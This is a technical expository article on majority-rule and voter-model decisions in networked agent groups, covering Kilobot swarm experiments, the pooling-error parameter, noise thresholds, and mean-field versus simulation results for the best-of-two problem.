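# Consensus, deadlock and convergence time in majority-rule decisions among networked agents with pooling error

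## The decision problem: two options, neighbours and votes

In collective decision-making without a leader, many individuals, each in touch with only some of the others, settle on a single choice. Honeybee swarms pick a new nest site this way, and engineers program groups of robots to choose the shorter path or the better place to work in the same way. In the best-of-n problem, a group must choose one of n options that differ in quality. With two options, A and B, this becomes the best-of-two problem. The term "agent" covers any individual in the group, whether a bee, a robot or a piece of software.

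In *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014) count the problem as solved only if every agent ends up favouring the best option. The definition in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) requires only a large majority. This looser standard suits physical machines because some of them will always break down.

### A swarm choosing between two sites

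Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, studied the problem with 100 Kilobots, cheap robots 3.3 cm across that move by vibration and exchange short infrared messages with others a few centimetres away. The arena measured 190 by 100 cm, with a "nest" in the middle and a site at either end, site A of quality 1 and site B of quality 0.5. Because Kilobots have limited sensing, beacons under the floor broadcast each site's quality to the robots that entered it.

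Each robot started in the nest with a random opinion, meaning the site it favoured. It wandered about the nest and broadcast its opinion for a random length of time, with a mean proportional to the quality of that site (8.4 minutes for A and 4.2 minutes for B). Just before leaving, it listened for three seconds, added its own opinion to the ones it had heard, and adopted whichever was more common. In a tie it kept its opinion. It then drove to the site it now favoured, measured the quality there, and returned to the nest to repeat the cycle.

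The researchers ran this experiment ten times in each of two settings, with each run lasting 90 minutes. When a robot could count up to 25 opinions, including its own, more than 90% of the swarm favoured A after about an hour. With a cap of five opinions, reaching that level took about ten minutes longer. The swarm levelled off above 95% and never became unanimous, because a few robots had dead batteries, short circuits after collisions or motors that needed recalibrating.

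No robot in this experiment compared the two sites. Each message contained an opinion and a random identifier but no measure of quality, so a robot that favoured B could not learn from its neighbours how good A was. Quality affected the decision only through broadcast time. Supporters of B broadcast for half as long as supporters of A, so a listening robot heard from them less than their numbers alone would predict. Valentini and colleagues point out that a majority rule would not favour the better site if broadcast times were equal, and that unequal times would change no opinions without a rule for switching. Honeybees similarly dance longer for a better site, and most visit only one or two of the candidates.

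Each robot could instead visit both sites and compare them. This would take two visits per robot, whereas each Kilobot made roughly seven trips in 90 minutes. The argument against this is that a single comparison is unreliable when measurements are noisy, and that the number of visits grows with the number of options. The 2014 simulations support the point about noise. Valentini and colleagues set the site qualities at 1 and 0.96875 and added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, more than six times the gap between the sites. With the largest errors, an agent comparing one reading of each site would pick the wrong one about 46% of the time. Yet the group's chance of agreeing on A was the same at every noise level they tried. However, they did not simulate agents that compare sites directly, and they only conjecture that avoiding comparison makes the group robust.

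### Votes and the weighted share

Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making*, drop the nest, the trips and the radio traffic and keep the voting. Their model has N agents, each holding opinion A or opinion B at any moment. The options have qualities Q_A and Q_B, with A the better one, and the only thing that matters about them is the quality ratio

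Q = Q_B / Q_A,

which lies between 0 and 1. For the Kilobots Q was 0.5. A ratio close to 1 means a hard choice, since the two options are then nearly as good as each other.

An agent hears votes only from its neighbours, the agents to which it has a direct link. Each neighbour votes for its own opinion, at a rate proportional to that option's quality. If n_A neighbours hold A and n_B hold B, the share of votes the agent hears for A is

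x_A = Q_A n_A / (Q_A n_A + Q_B n_B) = n_A / (n_A + Q n_B),

and the share for B is x_B = 1 − x_A. This is the weighted share. It is a headcount in which every supporter of B counts as only Q of a supporter.

If an agent has ten neighbours, four for A and six for B, and Q is 0.5, the six supporters of B cast only as many votes as three supporters of A would. A therefore wins with 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7 of the votes, about 57%, despite having fewer supporters. With Q = 0.9, the same neighbourhood gives A only 4/(4 + 5.4), about 43%, and B wins. A has the larger share whenever n_A is greater than Q n_B. Out of ten neighbours, A needs at least four supporters when Q is 0.5 and at least five when Q is 0.9, so at Q = 0.9 the difference in quality decides the outcome only when the neighbours are evenly split.

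The formula simplifies what happens in a real swarm. A Kilobot hears whichever robots broadcast nearby during its three seconds of listening, and even with the cap at 25 it had 8.57 opinions to count on average. Such a sample can contain too many supporters of B by chance. The weighted share replaces the sample with its long-run average. It also leaves out the agent's own opinion, which the Kilobots did count, and gives all agents the same Q, as if their separate quality estimates had already averaged out.

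### Two update rules and their origins

An agent uses a rule to choose an option from the votes it has heard. Under the weighted voter model, it copies one vote drawn at random, so it adopts A with probability x_A, which is 4/7 for the agent in the example. Under the weighted majority rule, it adopts whichever option has more votes, so the same agent would always adopt A. Reina and colleagues represent both rules with a single parameter, the pooling error α, which is 0 for the majority rule and 1 for the voter model.

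Both rules began as models of choices between equally good options. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace the voter model to a 1973 paper by Clifford and Sudbury on spatial conflict and to work by Holley and Liggett in 1975. In the basic version, the agents sit on a regular grid, and at each step one of them copies a random neighbour. Nothing favours either opinion, so the average share of each over many runs stays constant. An opinion that starts with 30% of the agents therefore has a 30% chance of eventually taking over the group.

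The physicist Serge Galam introduced the majority rule to this literature in 1986, when he described a hierarchy of elections. Small groups pick representatives by majority, the representatives form new groups and vote again, and so on until one representative is left. No one changes their opinion in this first version, but Galam later adapted it to model people who do. He also showed that a slight bias in the counting can matter a lot. If people debate in groups of four and a tie goes to the status quo, a reform needs more than 77% initial support to win.

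Krapivsky and Redner, in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* (2003), studied a version without ties. At each step they pick a group with an odd number of members, and every member adopts the group's majority opinion at once. If the members come at random from the whole population, the opinion that starts ahead almost always wins, and the chance that it loses shrinks exponentially as the population grows. In the model of Reina and colleagues, an agent looks at its neighbours on its turn, and only that agent may change its opinion. The exact times to agreement in the 2003 model therefore do not apply to it.

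Swarm robotics later added option quality to the problem, at first indirectly. In experiments on finding the shorter of two paths, robots met in groups of three at the start and took the path that most of the group preferred. Robots on the shorter path returned sooner and so took part in more votes. Because this weighting came from travel time, the method worked only when the better option was also the quicker one. In 2014, Valentini and colleagues introduced the weighted voter model, in which each agent set the length of its broadcast according to the quality it had measured. The 2015 Kilobot experiment kept these broadcasts but replaced random copying with the majority rule.

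### Taking turns on a network

Agents in these models usually update one at a time. The computer repeatedly picks an agent at random and applies the rule. In a group of N agents, N such updates make up a sweep (physicists say "Monte Carlo sweep"). Time is measured in sweeps because each agent updates once per sweep on average, which allows a fair comparison between groups of different sizes. In a large group, though, about 37% of the agents get no turn in a given sweep, while others get two or more. The alternative is to update all agents simultaneously, which Starnini and colleagues note can change the outcome of an otherwise identical model.

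The links between agents form a network. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, and the degree distribution gives the fraction of agents with each degree. If 500 agents stand in a circle and each is linked to the two nearest on either side, every agent has degree 4. In other networks, most agents have a handful of links and a few have dozens. The mathematics is simplest for the complete graph, in which every agent is linked to all the others, so each of the N agents has degree N − 1.

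When some agents have more links than others, it matters who copies whom. An agent with many links is more likely to be picked as a neighbour. If the agent whose turn it is copies a random neighbour, well-connected agents are therefore copied more often. If it instead pushes its opinion onto a random neighbour, well-connected agents have their opinions replaced more often. These two versions of the voter model behave identically on a regular grid but differently on an uneven network, where an opinion's chance of winning no longer equals its starting share in the copying version. The agents in Reina and colleagues' model listen and then change their own opinions, as in the copying version.

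### Mean-field equations and agent-based simulations

There are two main ways to predict what such a group will do. An agent-based simulation follows every agent, link and random choice, and must be run many times because the results vary. A mean-field model uses an equation for the share of agents holding A. It ignores chance fluctuations and, in its basic form, which agents are linked.

On a complete graph the equation takes only a few lines to derive. Let a be the share of agents holding A. In a large group every agent hears practically the same votes, so the weighted share is x_A = a/(a + Q(1 − a)) for all of them. Let P be the probability that an agent holds A after its turn, which depends on x_A and on the update rule but not on what the agent believed before. Over a short time, measured in sweeps, agents move from B to A at rate (1 − a)P and from A to B at rate a(1 − P). The difference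 is

da/dt = (1 − a)P − a(1 − P) = P − a.

Suppose 40% of the group holds A and Q is 0.5, the same proportions as in the neighbourhood above. Under the weighted voter model, P is 4/7 and A's share initially grows at 0.17 per sweep. Under the weighted majority rule, P is 1 and A's share initially grows at 0.6 per sweep.

The equation leaves out chance, and this is easiest to see when the options are equally good. With Q = 1 the voter model has P = a, so da/dt is zero and a group that starts at 40% should stay at 40%. In a simulation, the share drifts up and down by chance until one opinion disappears, which takes a time proportional to N on a complete graph. Chance also matters when one option is better. For qualities of 1 and 0.875, the mean-field model of Valentini and colleagues predicts agreement on A whenever at least one agent starts with A. In swarms of ten, however, the probability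 of agreeing on A was close to A's starting share, roughly as it would be if the options were equally good. This probability rose steeply as the swarms got larger.

Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation of Synchronous Discrete-Time Population Models*, describe the method as exact in the limit of infinitely many objects and often very accurate for as few as a hundred. They warn that it is likely to be wrong for small systems with more than one stable end state. This warning applies to small groups that can settle on either A or B.

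Physical robots add errors of their own. The equations that Valentini and colleagues wrote for the Kilobots predicted the end state correctly, but predicted that the robots would reach it about three times too fast, partly because robots obstructed each other and those with the same opinion clustered together.

A finer model for networks, the heterogeneous mean-field model, keeps a separate share for each degree, so agents with three links can behave differently from agents with thirty. It still treats all agents of the same degree alike. It therefore makes the same prediction for two networks with the same degree distribution but entirely different wiring, and distinguishing them requires simulation.

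Reina and colleagues simulated 500 agents on the complete graph, running each combination of Q and α 100 times from random starting shares and stopping after 50,000 time steps. They sorted the runs into three outcomes: all agents hold A, all hold B (a mistake), or both opinions are still present at the end, which they call a decision deadlock. The first two outcomes are consensus, and they are final because an agent that hears no votes for the other option has nothing to switch to. A group that is still split at the cut-off may be stuck or just slow, so the deadlock label needs support from the mean-field equation or from longer runs.

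## Pooling error: how an agent misjudges what its neighbours favour

The weighted voter model and the weighted majority rule differ in how strongly an agent responds to the votes it hears. Reina and colleagues put both on one scale with a formula for the probability that an agent holds an option after its turn, given that option's weighted share x:

P_α(x) = 1/2 − 1/2 (1 − 2x)^α if x ≤ 1/2,

P_α(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 (2x − 1)^α if x > 1/2.

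The pooling error α can be 0 or any positive number. The term in brackets is the gap between the two options' shares of the votes, which is 0.4 if one has 30% and the other 70%. The formula raises this gap to the power α and turns the result back into a probability. With α = 1 the gap doesn't change, so an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being adopted. With α = 0 every gap becomes 1, so the option with more votes is always adopted. Values between 0 and 1 widen the gap, and values above 1 narrow it.

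| Pooling error α | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted majority rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1 (weighted voter model) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The agent from the earlier example, which hears 4/7 of its votes for A, adopts A with probability 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 0.53 at α = 1.5.

### The shape of the curve

An agent adopts A with probability P_α(x) and B with probability P_α(1 − x), and the two add up to 1. Pooling error therefore favours neither option, and any advantage for A comes from the quality ratio Q in the weighted share.

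When all neighbours agree, the agent always agrees with them, because P_α(0) = 0 and P_α(1) = 1 for every α. Near unanimity, a higher pooling error gives a few dissenters more influence, because the slope of the curve below x = 1/2 is α(1 − 2x)^(α−1), which equals α at x = 0. An option with 2% of the votes thus has about a 1% chance of adoption at α = 0.5, 2% at α = 1 and 3% at α = 1.5.

Around an even split the effect is reversed. For α below 1 the curve is infinitely steep at x = 1/2, so a tiny lead in votes makes a visible difference. If an option has 51% of the votes, the agent adopts it with probability 0.57 at α = 0.5. For α above 1 the curve is flat at x = 1/2, and the same lead gives a probability of 0.501 at α = 1.5. At an exact tie, the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2 if α is positive. If α = 0, the formula contains zero to the power zero at a tie, so the majority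 rule needs a separate convention. Ties can occur even when the options have unequal numbers of supporters. At Q = 0.5, for example, one neighbour for A casts as many votes as two for B.

Agents with very large α switch at random across most splits of the vote but not near unanimity, although Reina and colleagues describe them as switching at random regardless of the votes. *On the impact of zealots in a population of susceptible agents* (Njougouo, Reina and colleagues, 2024) plots α = 100 as an example of random choice. At that value, in a fully connected group of 500 with equally good options, an agent that hears a single dissenter among its 499 neighbours adopts the dissenting opinion with probability 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. An agent that hears no dissenter never switches, so a group that starts unanimous stays unanimous.

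### Is pooling error a lack of effort?

Reina and colleagues interpret α as the inverse of cognitive effort. On this reading, the majority rule takes the most effort, copying one vote takes less, and an agent at very high α makes no attempt to coordinate. They suggest that the error may arise because an agent hears only some of its neighbours or records some of their opinions wrongly.

Later papers by members of the same group depart from this reading. Njougouo and colleagues (2024) also link low α to high cognitive load, but in a footnote they offer another interpretation, that the error grows with the number of opinions an agent samples because the agent has more to process. This is hard to reconcile with the α = 0 case, where the agent hears everyone and makes no error. Njougouo, Carletti and Tuci (2026), in *Collective decision-making with higher-order interactions on d-uniform hypergraphs*,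 treat α as a proxy for information lost in the interaction and call the formula "one possible choice". Their agents belong to several groups and listen to one group at a time, so the number of votes an agent hears depends on group size, and α describes only how well the agent combines them.

Both suggested causes are simple enough to work out directly. Suppose an agent hears three votes drawn at random and follows their majority. It adopts an option with share x if all three votes are for it (probability x³) or exactly two are (probability 3x²(1 − x)), which adds up to

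3x² − 2x³.

At x = 0.3 this is 0.216. A pooling error of 0.62 gives the same value at that point, but no single α fits the whole curve:

| Share of votes x | Three-vote majority | α that gives the same probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.83 |

The slopes of the two curves differ most at unanimity and at an even split. At unanimity the three-vote curve has slope 0, because a lone dissenter can win a vote of three only if the agent draws it twice. P_α has slope α there, which determines whether a few supporters of A can win back a group that has almost settled on B. At an even split the three-vote curve has slope 1.5, whereas P_α is infinitely steep for any α below 1.

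Larger samples do not remove the difference. With 25 votes, the slope at an even split rises to about 4, which is still finite, and the slope at unanimity remains 0. Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* that adding one vote to an odd sample changes nothing if the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin. Four votes are therefore equivalent to three, and an agent that samples two votes instead of one still follows the voter model.

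Sampling can reproduce the formula if the sample size varies in a particular way. For α between 0 and 1, the agent must hear one vote with probability α, three votes with probability α(1 − α)/3, and larger odd numbers with suitable probabilities. This works because the majority curve for 2h + 1 votes has a slope proportional to [x(1 − x)]^h, and the slope of P_α is a sum of such terms with positive weights. At α = 0.5 the agent would hear a single vote on half of its turns, three votes on 8% and more than seven on about 35%. The average sample size would be infinite. The sampling explanation is therefore possible in principle, but it requires an agent that hears very few votes on some turns and an almost unlimited number on others. The Kilobots described earlier did not sample this way; they followed the majority of 8.57 opinions on average.

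Sampling cannot explain values of α above 1, because following the majority of a random sample is never less accurate than copying one vote, and an agent with α above 1 is less accurate than an agent that copies one vote. An agent has α = 3 exactly if it hears three votes, follows them when they agree, and sides with the odd one out when they do not. Its probability of adoption is then x³ + 3x(1 − x)², which equals P_3(x). This agent hears as many votes as one that follows a three-vote majority, so a high α does not necessarily mean low effort.

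An agent that misreads votes can adopt B even when all its neighbours hold A, which P_α rules out. If each agent in a unanimous group of 500 copied one vote and had a 5% chance of misreading it, about 25 would leave the shared opinion in the first sweep. If each agent instead followed the majority of three votes, each with the same chance of error, the probability of leaving would fall from 0.05 to 0.007, or between three and four agents per sweep, but it would stay above zero however many votes each agent polled.

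Misreading hardly matters if an agent hears every vote in a large neighbourhood. With 30% of the votes for A and a 5% error rate, the agent records about 32% for A and still sees a clear majority for B. It behaves almost as it would with α = 0, except near an even split. Misreading does most damage when the agent also hears few votes, and the formula cannot represent these two sources of error separately.

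P_α is therefore better understood as a convenient curve between known models than as a description of a particular mistake. The choice of curve still matters, because its slopes at unanimity and at an even split largely determine what a group does. Researchers have measured update curves in animal groups and in language-model agents, and these measurements can be used to check the shape of P_α more directly.

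### Random opposition in the majority-vote model

Several other models add error to majority decisions, but they differ from pooling error in what happens when everyone agrees. The oldest discussed here is the majority-vote model, which M. J. de Oliveira introduced in 1992. An agent adopts the majority opinion of all its neighbours with probability 1 − q and the opposite opinion with probability q, even when the neighbours all agree. It settles ties with a coin toss. The two options are equally good.

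In the majority-vote model, an agent errs with the same probability q whatever the size of the majority. At q = 0.1, it errs on 10% of its turns whether its neighbours are split 51 to 49 or all agree, so consensus is never final. One opinion can still keep a lasting majority on a large complete graph if q is below 1/2. In the mean-field equation, its share settles at 1 − q. An agent with pooling error, by contrast, errs most when the votes are close.

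Fronczak and Fronczak (2016), in *Exact solution of the isotropic majority-vote model on complete graphs*, confirmed this threshold of 1/2 with an exact calculation. In the long run, the probability of a particular arrangement of opinions is proportional to ((1 − q)/q)^(|M|/2), where M is the difference between the numbers of agents on each side. When q is below 1/2, this factor is larger for lopsided arrangements, and the group spends most of its time with a clear majority. When q is above 1/2, the most likely state is an even split. Their simulations of 30 agents matched the formula.

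On a square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours, the threshold is much lower. De Oliveira estimated it at 0.075, with an uncertainty of 0.01. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Critical noise of majority-vote model on complex networks*, used a heterogeneous mean-field model to calculate how the threshold depends on degree. If every agent has k neighbours, their result is

q_c = 1/2 − 1/2 √(π/(2k)).

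This gives 0.36 for 20 neighbours and 0.44 for 100. The threshold rises with the number of neighbours because a small lead in the whole group is more likely to show up as a majority in a larger neighbourhood. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, 1/√k becomes the average of k divided by the average of k^(3/2). In networks with enough very well-connected agents, the threshold rises to 1/2, as on the complete graph.

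Chen and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on random networks of 500 to 10,000 agents. The two agreed well for large degrees and poorly for small ones, partly because the formula approximates a count of a few votes with a smooth bell curve. For four neighbours the formula gives a threshold of 0.19, more than twice the value on the square lattice. Counting the votes exactly only lowers this to 0.17, so most of the gap comes from the lattice's wiring, which a model based on degree alone cannot represent. *Quenched mean-field theory for the majority-vote model on complex networks* (2017) calculates the threshold from the actual list of links and predicts simulations better than the degree-based formula.

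*Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* (2015) separates two kinds of behaviour that "random opposition" can describe. A contrarian looks at the majority and does the opposite, while an independent agent ignores the majority and picks an option at random. When one agent updates at a time, the two differ only in scale, because an agent that tosses a coin on 20% of its turns opposes the majority on 10% of them.

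The type of error matters when a whole group changes opinion together. In *The impact of social noise on the majority rule model*, Muslim, Mulya and colleagues (2023) studied a model in which three randomly chosen agents meet and all adopt their majority opinion, except that with probability p they depart from this rule. In the independent version, each of the three then reverses its opinion with probability 1/2. In the contrarian version, all three switch if they had agreed, and otherwise nothing changes. On a complete graph, a majority persists up to p = 1/3 in the independent version but only up to p = 1/4 in the contrarian one. In *Effect of higher-order interactions on noisy majority-rule dynamics with random group sizes* (2026), the threshold also depends on the mix of group sizes.

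### Noisy messages in the 3-majority model

Noise can also affect the votes before an agent counts them. In *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021) analysed agents that update simultaneously, each drawing three opinions from the whole group and adopting the majority. A coin toss replaces each drawn opinion with probability p. The coin matches the original opinion half the time, so the agent misreads each vote with probability p/2. The noise is uniform, meaning that it favours neither option.

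The threshold is p = 1/3, at which one message in three is noise and one in six is wrong. It follows from the slope of the three-vote curve at an even split. Without noise the slope is 1.5, so if 51% of the group holds an opinion, about 51.5% will hold it after the next round. Noise pulls every share of votes towards one half and reduces the slope to 1.5(1 − p). A lead grows only if the slope is above 1, which requires p to be below 1/3. The slope is the same if the noise affects the agent's final decision instead of the votes, so the independent version of Muslim and colleagues has the same threshold. For pooling error with equally good options, the corresponding boundary is α = 1, where the curve changes from infinitely steep to flat.

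d'Amore and Ziccardi proved what happens on either side. For p below 1/3, a group of n agents reaches near-consensus in a number of rounds proportional to log n and stays there for a time that grows as a power of n. At p = 0.1, about 99% of the agents share an opinion in this state. The opinion that starts ahead wins if its lead is at least of the order of √(n log n) agents. For p above 1/3 the group loses all trace of the initial majority, again within about log n rounds.

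They also compared the rule with the "undecided-state" rule, which needs only one message per round. An agent that hears the other opinion becomes undecided, then adopts the next opinion it hears. The threshold for this rule is p = 1/2, so it tolerates more noise while using a third of the messages. It also gives agents a short memory, because an agent needs a second message to complete a change of opinion. Agents in the 3-majority model, like those with pooling error, start afresh on every turn.

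### Errors that favour one option

Uniform noise causes errors in both directions, and many of them cancel out. Cruciani and colleagues studied errors that all go in the same direction. Their agents sample k neighbours and follow the majority, while an adversary tries to turn a group that agrees on opinion A towards opinion B. In one version, the adversary changes each vote for A into a vote for B with probability p, but never changes votes for B. In the other, it leaves all votes unchanged and makes the agent adopt B with probability p.

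Both versions have the same threshold, which is 1/9 for three votes and a group that starts unanimously on A. In the first version, let y = (1 − p)x be the share of votes for A that remains after tampering. A majority for A can sustain itself only if 3y² − 2y³ = y/(1 − p) has a nonzero solution, or equivalently if (1 − p)(3y − 2y²) = 1. Since 3y − 2y² is at most 9/8, 1 − p must be at least 8/9. At the threshold, A's share among the agents is 27/32, or 84%. If p rises any further, the majority collapses rather than shrinking gradually to one half.

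Below the threshold, A keeps its majority for a number of rounds that grows faster than any power of the group size. Above it, B takes over within a number of rounds that does not depend on group size. These results apply to any network in which the smallest degree grows faster than log n. The threshold rises towards 1/2 as agents sample more votes, and it falls if A starts with a smaller majority. If agents copy a single vote, B overturns the majority quickly at any fixed p above zero.

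With three votes, a group can withstand uniform noise that corrupts up to one vote in six, but fails when an adversary corrupts more than one in nine of the votes for A. The quality ratio Q is also a bias, since it reduces the number of votes for B. Unlike the adversary's bias, it changes how often supporters vote but never produces a vote for an option that has no supporters. Consensus on B therefore remains final, however much better A is.

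## Agreement on the better or the worse option when every agent hears all the others

On the complete graph all agents hear practically the same votes, so one equation describes the effect of pooling error on the whole group. In the mean-field model, A's share a changes at rate P − a, where P is the probability that an agent holds A after its turn. Reina and colleagues replace P with their formula for pooling error:

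da/dt = P_α( a / (a(1 − Q) + Q) ) − a.

The fraction inside the brackets is A's weighted share, since a(1 − Q) + Q equals a + Q(1 − a). A's share of the group grows whenever agents adopt A with a probability higher than that share.

Suppose 20% of the agents hold A and the choice is hard, with Q = 0.9. A's weighted share is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.72), or 21.7%, whatever the agents do with the votes. Pooling error alone determines which way the group moves:

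| Pooling error α | Probability of adopting A | Initial change in A's share per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | −0.076 |
| 0.8 | 0.183 | −0.017 |
| 1 | 0.217 | +0.017 |
| 1.2 | 0.248 | +0.048 |

Agents that always follow the majority abandon the better option fastest. Agents that copy a single vote slowly bring it back.

### When a few dissenters can spread

For every α and Q, da/dt is zero when all agents hold A or all hold B, because nobody hears a vote for the other option. A consensus is stable if a small number of dissenters tends to disappear.

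Start with a group in which almost everyone holds B. For small a, A's weighted share is about a/Q. The slope of P_α at zero is α, so an agent adopts A with a probability of about αa/Q, and

da/dt ≈ (α/Q − 1)a.

The few supporters of A multiply if α is greater than Q and die out if it is smaller. In a group that almost entirely holds A, let b be the small share that holds B. B's weighted share is about Qb, which gives

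db/dt ≈ (αQ − 1)b.

Here the dissenters multiply only if α is greater than 1/Q.

Both conditions compare the number of supporters a rare opinion gains with the number it loses. A supporter of a rare opinion takes one turn per sweep on average and nearly always gives up its opinion on that turn. During the same sweep, its votes win over α/Q other agents if it holds A, or αQ if it holds B. With α = 1 and Q = 0.9, a rare A gains 1.11 supporters for each one it loses, and a rare B gains 0.9.

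The two boundaries, α = Q and α = 1/Q, separate three regimes:

| Pooling error | Range at Q = 0.9 | Consensus on B | Consensus on A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α < Q | below 0.90 | stable | stable | the starting share decides |
| Q < α < 1/Q | 0.90 to 1.11 | unstable | stable | A wins |
| α > 1/Q | above 1.11 | unstable | unstable | both opinions persist |

"Unstable" applies only when at least one agent dissents. In the middle regime, A wins from any start with some supporters of A, provided the group is large enough that chance does not eliminate them.

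The middle regime is wide for easy choices and narrow for hard ones. It runs from 0.5 to 2 at Q = 0.5, but only from 0.99 to 1.01 at Q = 0.99. The weighted voter model, α = 1, is the only setting that lies inside it at every Q below 1. Its equation simplifies to

da/dt = (1 − Q)a(1 − a) / (a + Q(1 − a)),

which is positive for every mixed group.

The slopes at the two ends describe only groups close to consensus. In an appendix to the 2023 preprint of their paper, Reina and colleagues use these slopes to show that at least one mixed balance point must exist in the first and third regimes. Their argument does not rule out several in those regimes, or a pair in the middle one.

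Solving the balance condition for α settles the matter. Under the exact majority rule the votes are tied at a = Q/(1 + Q). If A's share is below that value, a balance point at share a requires

α = ln(1 − 2a) / ln(1 − 2x),

where x is A's weighted share. Both logarithms start from zero at a = 0, and the ratio of their slopes is Q − (1 − Q²)a²/(Q(1 − 2a)), which falls as a rises. The required α therefore falls steadily as well, from Q when a is near zero to 0 at the tie. Each α between 0 and Q has exactly one balance point in this range, and larger values have none. Between the tie and one half there can be no balance, because agents adopt A with a probability of at least one half. The same calculation for shares above one half gives a single mixed balance point if α exceeds 1/Q and none otherwise, so the three regimes hold for all starting shares.

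### The tipping share as an error rate

In the first regime the balance point is the tipping share. A group ends on A if it starts above this share and on B if it starts below. For the exact majority rule the tipping share is the tie, Q/(1 + Q), which is 0.33 at Q = 0.5 and 0.47 at Q = 0.9. For other values of α, the formula with the two logarithms has to be solved numerically.

If the number of agents that start with A is random, with every number equally likely, the tipping share is also the predicted error rate. At a tipping share of 0.43, for instance, 43% of the starts lie below it and lead to B. Reina and colleagues plot the tipping share for Q = 0.9 without listing its values, so the figures below are fresh calculations from their equation:

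| Pooling error α (Q = 0.9) | Tipping share and predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | 0 |

A group that ignored quality and always followed its initial majority would be wrong in half of these runs. With exact majority voting, the difference in quality changes the outcome only if A starts with between 47.4% and 50% of the agents, so it prevents a mistake in fewer than 3% of the runs.

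Raising α from 0 to 0.5 changes almost nothing. Most of the improvement comes just below the boundary at α = Q, where the tipping share falls roughly as the square root of Q − α. Even at α = 0.899, the tipping share is about 0.11. A designer who knew Q only approximately would therefore gain little by setting α slightly too low, and would do better to aim for the middle of the safe range.

For a fixed pooling error, harder choices produce more mistakes. At α = 0.5 the predicted error rate is zero for Q = 0.5, 0.31 for Q = 0.6, 0.44 for Q = 0.8 and 0.47 for Q = 0.9.

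### Simulations of 500 agents

Reina and colleagues checked the equation against agent-based simulations in two ways. In the first, they fixed Q at 0.9, started every run with 100 of the 500 agents holding A, and varied α between 0 and 2. For each value of α, they ran 21 simulations of 50,000 time steps and averaged the final share of A. Below α = 0.9, the groups ended on B. Between 0.9 and 1.11, they ended on A, apart from some deviations that the researchers attributed to the group's finite size. Above 1.11, the average followed the predicted mixture.

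All these runs began at 20%, so they test only whether the tipping share is above or below 20%. According to the equation, the tipping share crosses 20% at α = 0.895, which is hard to distinguish from 0.90 in a group of this size. The runs would have looked much the same if the tipping share at α = 0.5 had been 35% instead of 47%.

The second set is the grid of Q and α values described earlier, with 100 runs per combination and every starting number of supporters of A equally likely. Mistakes occurred mainly where the equation has two stable outcomes, and they became more common as Q rose. This set tests the tipping share better, because the share affects how often B wins. With 100 runs, an observed error rate near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.47 from 0.43 at a single setting. The predicted fall from 0.43 to zero between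 α = 0.8 and α = 0.9 is easily large enough to detect.

The equation also promises too much at α = 1, where it predicts no mistakes at all. Under the weighted voter model, if k agents hold A, the next change of opinion takes a supporter away from A with a probability Q times that of adding one. This ratio is the same at every k, apart from a tiny correction because agents do not hear themselves. The number of supporters therefore follows a lopsided random walk, a standard problem known as gambler's ruin, and A wins with probability

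(1 − Q^k) / (1 − Q^N).

*Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) derives the same expression for a voter model in which supporters of the worse option update their opinions more often. The ratio of the two update probabilities replaces Q.

At Q = 0.9 in a group of 500, a single supporter of A has a 10% chance of winning over the whole group. Ten supporters succeed 65% of the time and 50 supporters 99.5% of the time. Averaged over uniformly random starts, the error rate is about 2%. It rises to about 19% at Q = 0.99, because A's advantage is so small that chance can eliminate even a hundred supporters. The voter model's guarantee therefore holds only when N(1 − Q) is large, so options closer in quality require a larger group.

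### Why more careful agents can make a less reliable group

Votes carry only weak information about quality. If 10% of the group holds A and Q is 0.9, A receives 11% of the votes, and that extra percentage point is the only sign that A is better. An agent that copies one vote preserves the full difference, because it adopts A with a probability of 11%. This probability falls to 5.8% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 0.

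An agent with a low pooling error accurately identifies which opinion has more votes. Such agents amplify any existing lead. A, the better option, has a larger share of the votes than of the supporters, even when it is far behind, but this small advantage is outweighed by the much larger advantage that amplification gives the more popular option. Because amplification helps whichever option is ahead, the outcome depends on whether A or B led at the start.

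Pooling error helps whichever option has fewer votes. Whenever A has less than half the votes, a higher α makes an agent more likely to adopt A. The same is true of B when B is behind, so accuracy does not keep improving as α rises. Once α exceeds 1/Q, even the worse option can no longer be eliminated. Reina and colleagues accordingly find that decisions are most reliable at moderate levels of pooling error, though they take longer to reach.

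They also describe decisions by careful agents as "more democratic", which is fair in the sense that the initial majority usually prevails. Whether that is a fault depends on what the initial opinions are based on. If they reflect some knowledge of the options, a rule that preserves the majority also preserves that knowledge. In the model, the initial opinions reflect no such knowledge, and the agents can learn about quality only through the votes.

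The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption of a uniformly random start. In the Kilobot experiment, each robot began with a random opinion. If each of 500 agents tosses a coin, A's starting share has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around one half. For exact majority voting at Q = 0.9, the start then falls on the wrong side of the tie about 11% of the time, compared with 47% for a uniform start. With coin tosses, this happens about 31% of the time in a group of 100 and 0.01% of the time in a group of 5,000. A large group of careful agents is therefore almost perfectly reliable under these conditions. It is less reliable if B has a head start, for example because the agents discovered B first.

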